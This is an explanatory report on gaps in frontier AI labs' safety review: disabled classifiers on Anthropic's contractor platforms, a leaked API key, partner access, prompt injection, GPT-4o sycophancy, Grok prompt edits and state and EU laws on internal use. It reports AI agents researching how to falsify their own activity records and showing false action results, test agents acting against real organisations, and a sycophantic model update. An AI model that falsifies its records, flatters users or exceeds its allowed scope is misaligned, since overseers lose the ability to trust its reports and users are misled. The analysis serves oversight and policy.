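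Their work confirms the scale of the agents' activity and much of what the agents were trying to do. The team also found that agents researched ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the records contained places where the displayed result of an action was false. These examples were small and easy to spot, and the team did not see agents successfully alter the original records. Even so, the finding is particularly important for offline monitoring, because a company that reviews activity afterwards needs records that the model can't change. There was too much material for the team's three people to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

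The review did not examine OpenAI's decisions. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs among the subjects the review did not cover. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of who knew what in May, June and July and the results in the table above therefore rely on OpenAI's own reporting. OpenAI had reasons to present its customer products as safe, but it also published several facts that reflect badly on its staff, which makes the basic sequence of events easier to believe.

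Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. No findings from it appear to have been published by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly light assessment that relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. METR did this review without the access Anthropic promised for the incident investigation, so the review cannot confirm how the company missed four incidents in its own tests.

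## Contractor and partner access

AI companies also give models with weaker safeguards to people who are not their employees. Some are contractors, whose conversations with a model become training data. Others are partners, such as security companies and government testers, who need the model to do things that the public version blocks.

### How contractors reach a model

In a typical *human feedback* task, a contractor logs in to a web platform and types a message, and sees two replies from the model. The contractor picks the better one, perhaps explains the choice, and continues the conversation. The developer then trains the model to produce more replies like the ones contractors preferred.

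The vast majority of the people on Anthropic's platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the model, according to The Next Web. This gave them roughly the access a customer gets from a chat app, whereas someone who only rates a fixed set of answers can't ask the model anything. Some of them did *red-teaming*, which means trying to make the model produce harmful answers so that the developer can correct it. Red-teamers have to ask dangerous questions, so nobody would find it odd if one asked a lot of them.

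Anthropic left the screening of contractors to outside vendors. In its August 2026 report, it concedes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the danger that someone makes a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic worries mainly about people with modest resources, because a well-resourced group could probably make such a weapon without AI. It adds that, before April 2026, someone who wanted to make one could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Vendors presumably look for good writing, relevant knowledge and reliability, and a would-be attacker with a biology degree might have all three.

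### A setting that hid its own effects

Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on these platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with such classifiers, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people used the platforms and had about 133 million exchanges with the models, or around 2,700 per person and 400,000 a day.

The internal-use setting that caused the gap kept the system from blocking dangerous requests or answers and from recording the ones a classifier would have flagged.

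The setting disabled both the blocking and the records, so Anthropic's reviewers saw no warnings and the contractors weren't interrupted. Someone would probably have noticed if it had disabled only one. With only the blocking disabled, the classifiers would still have flagged dangerous requests, and a reviewer who followed up on a flag would have seen that the model had answered. With only the records disabled, contractors would still have had requests blocked, and this would have happened to the red-teamers constantly.

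As ai.rud.is explains, the setting suppressed the record of classifier warnings, but Anthropic still had transcripts it could search later. Anyone who read enough of them could have discovered the gap, though there was no warning to prompt a search.

A platform that produced no warnings for months should have looked broken. Anthropic's later review identified 378 high-risk transcripts from red-teaming exercises, more than one a day on average, and a working classifier should have flagged many of them. To notice the problem, someone would have needed a count of warnings for each route and some idea of the normal number, because without that comparison a count of zero could be mistaken for an absence of risky use.

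### What a later review can find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had written on the platforms and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially *dual-use*, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

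Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It thinks a person would need to work with a model repeatedly over weeks to get serious help with a biological weapon.

A review like this is good at finding long, open misuse. If it caught only 30% of harmful transcripts, each independently, someone who produced 20 of them would have less than a 0.1% chance of escaping notice, whereas someone who needed a single answer would have a 70% chance. The remaining risk therefore depends largely on whether a single answer can give an attacker meaningful help. Mowshowitz thinks it can, because an attacker may be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. Anthropic's view seems right for a novice, who would need help at every stage. Mowshowitz's objection applies better to a trained biologist, and a vendor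 looking for people to write difficult biology questions might well hire one.

The assumption of independence also makes the review look more effective, since someone who disguised every question in the same way might get past it every time. A reviewer who reads only the questions would also miss a dangerous answer to an innocently worded question.

Anthropic argues that it needs to keep more customer data because the requests in a weapons project can look harmless one at a time and suspicious only together. If Sonnet 5 judged each transcript separately, it could also have missed a project spread over many short conversations. Contractors averaged thousands of exchanges each, so they had plenty of opportunity to split up a project this way.

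The red-teaming transcripts are the hardest to clear. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even reading every transcript might not have been enough, because a real attempt and a good exercise can contain the same questions. The vendors' records of who had which assignment would help more, because they could show whether a red-teamer had strayed from the assigned subject or kept asking for details after showing that the model would answer.

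Based on the review, it is unlikely that anyone used the platforms openly and at length to develop a weapon. The review is much weaker evidence against misuse by a careful person who asked only a few specific questions, especially if asking them was part of that person's job.

### The correction to the February report

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, about nine months into the gap. The company now writes that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report covered the routes by which customers and staff use the models, and contractors belong to neither group. An author working from a list of products and internal tools can easily leave out a platform built to collect training data.

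Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, the change applies to help with known chemical and biological weapons. A risk rating also has to cover harm that could have happened, so the higher rating is consistent with the conclusion that the gap probably did no harm. The February rating assumed a protection that was missing for a large group of people, and it would have been wrong even if they were all honest.

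Since the discovery, Anthropic sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would take it as a sign that they may have found a route without any. A developer who assumes instead that the person found wording that gets past the classifiers might spend months improving them and leave the unprotected route open.

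The account of the gap comes from Anthropic alone. METR's October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered the report's section on misalignment but not the one on biological weapons. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, though it removed nothing. The basic facts about the gap are credible, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure. An outside check would be most valuable for the reassuring conclusion that nobody misused the platforms.

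Anthropic says it discloses failures like this partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In the closest case described so far, OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had missed some training runs and other tool use, but that case did not involve outside contractors. Other developers also collect human feedback through vendors, so they could have made the same mistake. The lack of disclosures is poor evidence that they have not.

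### The contractors with an API key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate problem with its data-labelling vendors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show it has permission. They then used models outside their assigned work.

Vendors screen people, but anyone with a copy of an API key can use it, whether or not they were screened. A key can also let its user make requests outside the platform's tasks and run a program that sends them all day, faster than a person could type them.

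The contractors' access lasted several weeks. For about two of them it included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally, and the model ran there without any blocking by biological classifiers. A few people hired to produce training data could therefore use a more capable model than most paying customers could, with fewer checks.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access path the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data, and the access ran through the vendor's environment rather than the service that customers use. Anthropic acted quickly once it had a report, but the several weeks before the report are a better measure of how well it could detect such access on its own, and it learned of the problem only when an outsider pointed it out.

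Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have used the models for biological weapons, and would worry much more about *distillation*, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. The new model might have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack, as ai.rud.is reports it, requires roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement at coding, cyberattacks or biology in the model trained on them. Over two weeks, that is about 30 transcripts an hour, which would be easy for a program but very hard for a few people typing. That volume should also have stood out in the logs, so Anthropic's check is more convincing on distillation than it would be on a single dangerous answer.

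### What partners agree to

Unlike the contractors, partners get reduced safeguards because Anthropic has decided they should. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

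Anthropic reports that, in the previous pair of models, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where Fable 5's classifiers did not trigger, but only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they did. A security company searching its own software for flaws would therefore lose much of the new model's benefit if it used Fable 5, the public version, instead of Mythos 5. Partners get access to Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, which aims to secure important software.

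Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an explicitly non-binding plan from October 2024 for deciding which partners should get access. The company would assess a potential partner's overall trustworthiness and whether the intended use was beneficial. It called this vetting a "compensating control".

Contractor access undermined Anthropic's system for approving exemptions from its biological classifiers. In February 2026, nearly five times as many people used contractor platforms without the classifiers as had approved exemptions. Anthropic had not vetted these contractors or their reasons for needing unfiltered access, and most of them probably didn't need it.

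Even careful vetting is limited because it mainly checks people. The UK AI Security Institute would easily meet both of Anthropic's criteria, yet its test agents acted against real people and organisations in July. The staff's good purpose did not control what an agent did while nobody was watching it.

Since then, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules on isolation, scope and live monitoring. These rules apply in full when a partner runs cybersecurity evaluations with its own test environments or agents. They fit other partners less well. For example, a company that uses Mythos 5 to defend its network needs the model to work on real systems, so it can't confine the model to a sealed test environment.

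On 31 August, Anthropic was still developing companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, and it released Mythos 5.1 the next day. Partners probably had ordinary contract terms already, but releasing the model before the rules is still a weakness. Anthropic could have made access to the new model conditional on agreeing to the rules, which would have been easier than asking partners to accept restrictions after they had built the model into their work.

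Attackers can also steal a partner's access. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key against that customer's own systems, and that it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Partly for this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, even for customers who had chosen zero retention. Some customers in heavily regulated industries may object or leave. But for a partner without blocking classifiers, those records could be one of the few ways to discover that someone else is using its key.

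An attacker without the key could still try to hijack an exempted partner's agent and use it for weapons research. AI agents sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they read, a problem known as *prompt injection*. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give anyone meaningful help. It reasons that criminals already have a financial incentive to hijack agents on a large scale and use them for ordinary work at somebody else's expense, yet no significant operation of this kind appears to have succeeded.

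That is reasonable evidence that large-scale hijacking is difficult. It is less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one exempted agent and does not care whether the attack is worth the effort. Such an attacker would still have to find a suitable agent. If Anthropic is right that weapons work takes weeks of repeated interaction, the attacker would also have to keep control of the agent for that long without the partner noticing.

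## Product launches, updates and labels that change which review applies

A company's public products usually get its fullest review, but somebody first has to decide that a change counts as a launch. If staff regard it as a test, a variant or a routine update, fewer checks may apply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each candidate model for ChatGPT went through automated tests, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety evaluations and a small trial with users. OpenAI added tests for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, only for models that might be at the frontier, among the most capable in existence. It published a *system card*, a report on a model's safety tests, for "big new launches". The review a model received therefore depended on somebody judging whether it was near the frontier and whether its launch was big.

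### The GPT-4 trial in India

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, and in 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that models above agreed capability thresholds went through this review before their first release. But in 2022, Microsoft's Bing search engine showed some users in India results from an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

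When Kevin Roose reported the claim in the New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied it, saying the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After checking further, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards. In 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell also testified in court about the tests, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

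It is less certain what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell them about the trial, and that he said the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. This account relies on insiders, and the directors had come to distrust Altman by the time they briefly fired him in November 2023.

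A small trial before a full launch exposes few people and can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but the results have to reach whoever decides on the launch. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have received hostile answers from the Bing chatbot months before February 2023, when it told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and Microsoft had to reassure the public. The users' complaints were a warning about the product, although the answers may not have come from GPT-4, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing in India since late 2020 with earlier models.

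Approving a model once it is in use is a poor substitute for reviewing it beforehand. Late approval does not protect people who have already used the model, and a board that wants to refuse has to ask colleagues to withdraw it.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI's executives disagreed about whether the board had to review a new model, which Hagey identifies as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need the board's review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, describes her video deposition, which lawyers played at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*,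 reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer. According to AI Directory's summary of the testimony, Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati sent the model to the board anyway. The exemption was therefore disputed, and the review went ahead.

Murati gave this evidence under oath, and she had no obvious wish to see Altman removed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023. Still, her testimony doesn't rule out an honest misunderstanding between Altman and the lawyers. The jury's verdict for OpenAI doesn't settle this either, because Musk's case was about whether the company had improperly abandoned its nonprofit purpose.

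The rule was ambiguous. If the board had already reviewed GPT-4, one could argue that a cheaper version with similar abilities was not a first release, or that it was, because OpenAI had trained it differently and it might behave differently. The exemption, if there was one, seems to have depended on one executive's report of a conversation. If OpenAI had required a signed exemption that colleagues could look up, Murati would not have needed to ask Kwon what he had said.

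OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT as a free "research preview" in November 2022 had led to a similar complaint. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released it without telling them. Their complaint was about board oversight and does not show that OpenAI skipped safety tests.

### An "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. Google published the *model card*, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Critics told Fortune (2025) that the delay broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. After the card appeared, Fortune reported that Google called any such suggestion "inaccurate".

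Google said it delayed the card because the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company releases experimental models in a limited way to get feedback, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Doshi said Google had already tested the model for safety, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

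That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a missing card means missing tests, but it does less to show that Google kept its promises. The 2023 commitment covered significant new public releases of models more powerful than those then on the market, and it made no exception for experiments. Google also opened the experimental version to all users of its Gemini app within a week of launch. After that, the "experimental" label indicated only how finished Google thought the model was, because access was no longer limited.

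Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". In it, Google promised a detailed technical report after the model family became generally available, which happened in June, nearly three months after the first release. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. A model may never get past that stage. A footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page says Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". Under that practice, the public can use an experimental model for months, and Google can replace it, without a full report ever being required.

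### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In its announcement, OpenAI said the model was much better than GPT-4o at programming and reported a score of about 55% on a widely used test of software repair, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a fuller reason. He said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a published system card. OpenAI also launched a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

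Heidecke's argument works well for dangers that grow with ability. If a stronger model can't help a novice make a weapon, a weaker one from the same company probably can't either. The argument is weaker for faults that come from the details of training, because a less capable model can be more likely to answer harmful requests or flatter its users, and comparing the models' intelligence wouldn't reveal either fault.

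The standard for "frontier" also rises as the best models improve, so a model that would have needed a full report last year can be released this year without one, even though its users face the same risks. A fixed capability level avoids this problem. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a launch's name alone can't exempt it from comparison with earlier models. But labels still mattered elsewhere in 2026. Google DeepMind, for example, used "new" narrowly for its Gemini models.

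### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in less than a year, so another probably seemed routine. It finished releasing the next update on 25 April 2025. The model became noticeably *sycophantic*, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

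The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case differs from the others because the update did go through OpenAI's normal review. The table shows what each check found.

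| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial lacked measures that would reveal sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results |
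| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reported no failure | Those that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not asked its testers to check for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' vague unease against several favourable measurements, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

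A larger user trial would probably not have changed the decision. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, it would only have measured that preference more precisely. The testers could notice the problem because they judged the answers against OpenAI's idea of good behaviour, not just by whether they enjoyed them.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A more gradual release would have exposed fewer people, but it might also have delayed the discovery, since the small trial had not revealed the problem and it became clear only after everyone had the update.

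OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and this affected what it told users more than how it tested the model. It did not announce the update in advance for that reason, and its release notes gave too little detail. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had begun to praise everything they wrote had little information about why.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and false statements as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers who explain what bothers them could reveal problems that don't show up in thumbs-up ratings.

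OpenAI has visibly done some of this. It reported tests for sycophancy in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept the most important promise, because a launch that OpenAI blocks on a tester's advice may leave no public trace.

### xAI's account of the Grok prompt edit

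On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's *prompt*, the standing instructions it receives with every request, at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change broke company policy and bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes.

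A prompt edit needs no training and can take effect almost at once. Tests that start only when a company has a new model will miss it, even though the edit may change what every user sees. OpenAI used a prompt edit to tone down GPT-4o quickly on a Sunday night. A full launch review for every edit would make such repairs too slow. Approval by a second employee takes minutes and would have been enough to stop a change like the one at xAI, if the system had enforced it.

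xAI admitted that its review had failed, but it did not publicly identify the person or explain how they got round the process. Theories about who ordered the edit therefore remain speculation. The company had already had a warning. In February 2025, Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, acknowledged that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. That edit told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The gap in May was thus an unenforced one, and xAI had reason to know that people could edit the prompt without approval.

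After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI said the cause was an update to the software that supplied the bot's input, not the underlying model. The update was active for 16 hours. The May fixes seem to have been too narrow, because a check on the prompt may not catch a change in the software that assembles it. Publishing the prompt also helps outsiders only if it matches what the bot receives.

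### Google's "Green Lane"

A company can also keep its review but speed it up. Nico Grant reported in the New York Times in January 2023 that Google, alarmed by the success of ChatGPT, had created a "Green Lane" to get its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve AI products faster. Under proposals in a company presentation, development teams would also do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google said it continued to test its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

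The three proposals would weaken review in different ways. With less time, reviewers would find fewer problems. If reviewers working at a steady rate would find half of all serious problems in ten days, they would find about 29% in five, though Google could make up the difference by assigning more reviewers. Extra staff would not compensate for the other two changes, because one lets a team judge its own product and the other lets a product pass with problems that would previously have stopped it.

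A faster queue makes sense for changes that rarely cause harm, such as a correction to a menu. But Google's Green Lane was for some of its most important new products, which the company badly wanted to release at the time.

In April 2023, Grant and Karen Weise reported in the same newspaper that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing its chatbot, Bard. According to their sources, Jen Gennai, who led the review group, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Gennai disputed part of this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. Google said it had limited Bard's first release because of these debates, so the reviewers apparently had some influence. Still, by Gennai's account, calling Bard an experiment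 took away their say over whether to launch it.

### When the app and the developer interface differ

A model that has passed its launch review can still behave differently in the company's own app than through its API, where outside developers may have to supply their own instructions and filters. A dispute over this difference followed a test of chatbots before the US midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported the test results for NPR, the American public radio network, on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

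Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test in which the Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

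Anthropic responded that the researchers had done some of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

Both statements could be true. The API might have lacked safeguards without affecting these answers, because a filter for harmful requests does not correct an outdated registration deadline. Access to current information would matter more, and developers often have to turn on web search themselves. If the two sets of answers were comparable, the missing safeguards do not explain Claude's high error rate.

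The weight this comparison deserves depends partly on how many questions it includes. Suppose Claude answered a third of the questions wrong through the API and a quarter wrong on the web. If each route got different questions, a researcher would need about 460 per route to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Fewer might be enough if both routes got the same questions, but a comparison of 50 could easily miss the difference. Anthropic could resolve the matter by asking the full set of questions through both routes and publishing the answers.

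The same argument had come up after about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models through developer interfaces in January 2024 and rated half of the answers inaccurate. In their account in the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Meta dismissed the findings as meaningless, saying they did not match what people normally experience with a chatbot.

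That objection is reasonable for judging how well a company's own chatbot informs voters. But other businesses build products on the same interfaces, and their users get whatever protections those businesses have added. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a voter who uses another company's app built on Claude may be less protected than one who uses Claude.ai, and probably has no way to know. Researchers should therefore test both routes and report the results separately.

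A company may also fix a problem in one product but not in another. In an NPR test, five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates. After the reporter claimed to be in a hurry and tried two or three prompts, all except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to an imaginary liberal voter and an imaginary conservative one. Anthropic replied that Claude's lists were based on criteria in the prompts, and that such requests made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. It also said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to handle these requests better. Those instructions do not apply to the API, so a developer who builds a voter guide on Claude has to write equivalent ones, and may not know that Anthropic found them necessary.

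## How laws treat internal use, research and release

Companies wrote most of the rules described so far and can change them, but California, New York and the European Union have made parts of this review compulsory for developers of the most powerful models. Some provisions in their laws require companies to manage risks from internal use, which narrows the gap in review between routes, while others require more for a public release, which widens it.

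| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; public reports start when outsiders get access | Nearly the same, plus registration before developing or operating such a model in New York | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties for models that pose systemic risks |
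| Does internal use count? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Disputed |
| Regular reports | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A report to the AI Office on each model that goes on the market, including its use in developing other models |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
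| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

### What California and New York require

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the two state laws have nearly identical text and that neither sets a minimum standard of safety. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must then follow that framework. A company with a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal duties than one with a vague framework, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

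Both laws define deployment as giving a third party access to a model. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, but internal use requires no public report. The developer must review its risk assessments and protections when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", so it may be able to justify a longer interval.

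Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose ten engineers keep thousands of agents running day and night, while 3,000 office workers each ask a model one question a day. The engineers use the model more extensively if the amount of work counts, but the office workers do if the number of people counts. A company that wanted to postpone its review could choose whichever measure gave the lower figure.

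Contractors' access is even harder to classify. SB 53's definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives third parties mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so it probably did not cover the contractors who rated Claude's answers. It is also unclear whether their access counted as internal use, because they worked for outside vendors. A route with about 50,000 users might therefore have triggered neither kind of review.

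Both laws require incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. But SB 53 treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that escapes a test and only steals data might not qualify on that ground. California's law, unlike New York's act, also protects some employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a missing filter might not be covered.

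### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the EU rules and a proposed federal law, and found three gaps in how they treat internal systems: unclear scope, compliance judged at one moment, and regulators' lack of information. The scope is unclear partly because "extensively" is undefined. As a remedy, they suggest basing duties on what a model does, including whether the company relies on it for important work, whether it can reach sensitive systems and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would find it hard to verify a company's answers to these questions. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might not reflect the risk.

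Compliance is hard to judge at one moment because an internal model may have no stable version. Engineers can retrain it on the company's code, connect it to new tools and adapt copies for different teams. Staff may also go from trying a model to depending on it without anyone deciding to deploy it. The EU Code deals with this better than a fixed date would. It requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to more tools, although the company still decides which changes are material.

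Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late to affect a decision. Suppose a state receives one every 13 weeks, and a company starts using a new model at a random point between them. If staff use the model for six weeks before the public learns of it, as happened with Mythos Preview, there is a 46% chance that a summary arrives during those weeks. With three weeks of internal use, the chance is 23%. If no summary arrives during that period, the state first reads about it after it has ended.

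Regulators have fewer ways to learn about an internal model than about a public one, which customers, journalists and researchers can examine. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to verify those summaries. An honest summary can also be wrong. For example, one based on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have omitted the contractor platforms, as the report did.

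The federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about. The Act's ban on unapproved deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. New York's registration rule would let officials identify which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use internally.

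### A proposal for reports on internal use

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to give companies one report format that would suit all three sets of rules. Under the guide, a company would report on any model that posed a higher risk than anything it had released, whether because the model was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or had unusual training that made misalignment harder to rule out. A helpful-only version of an older model could therefore need a report.

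The company would have to argue that internal use was acceptably safe. It would consider whether the model, or a malicious employee using it, had the means and motive to cause serious harm, and the opportunity to do so undetected. If a change weakened that argument, the company would send a new report within 14 days. It would also report quarterly, to cover small changes that had added up. It would give regulators details of its controls on employees in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help someone evade the controls.

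The proposal's fourteen-day reporting deadline is less than half the time Anthropic allows itself to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, but staff could still start using the model before the report was due. The proposal also deliberately leaves out honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting other people's computing jobs. It would have caught the contractor gap only if Anthropic had known that the platforms had fewer safeguards.

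Outsiders would still struggle to check the reports, as Charnock and colleagues say of internal-use disclosures generally. They note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Independent checks are therefore possible, at least when companies agree to them.

### Does the EU Act cover internal deployment?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models and AI systems separately. An AI system combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to do useful work. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Most leading Western developers have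 signed it, but Meta has not (Euronews, 2026).

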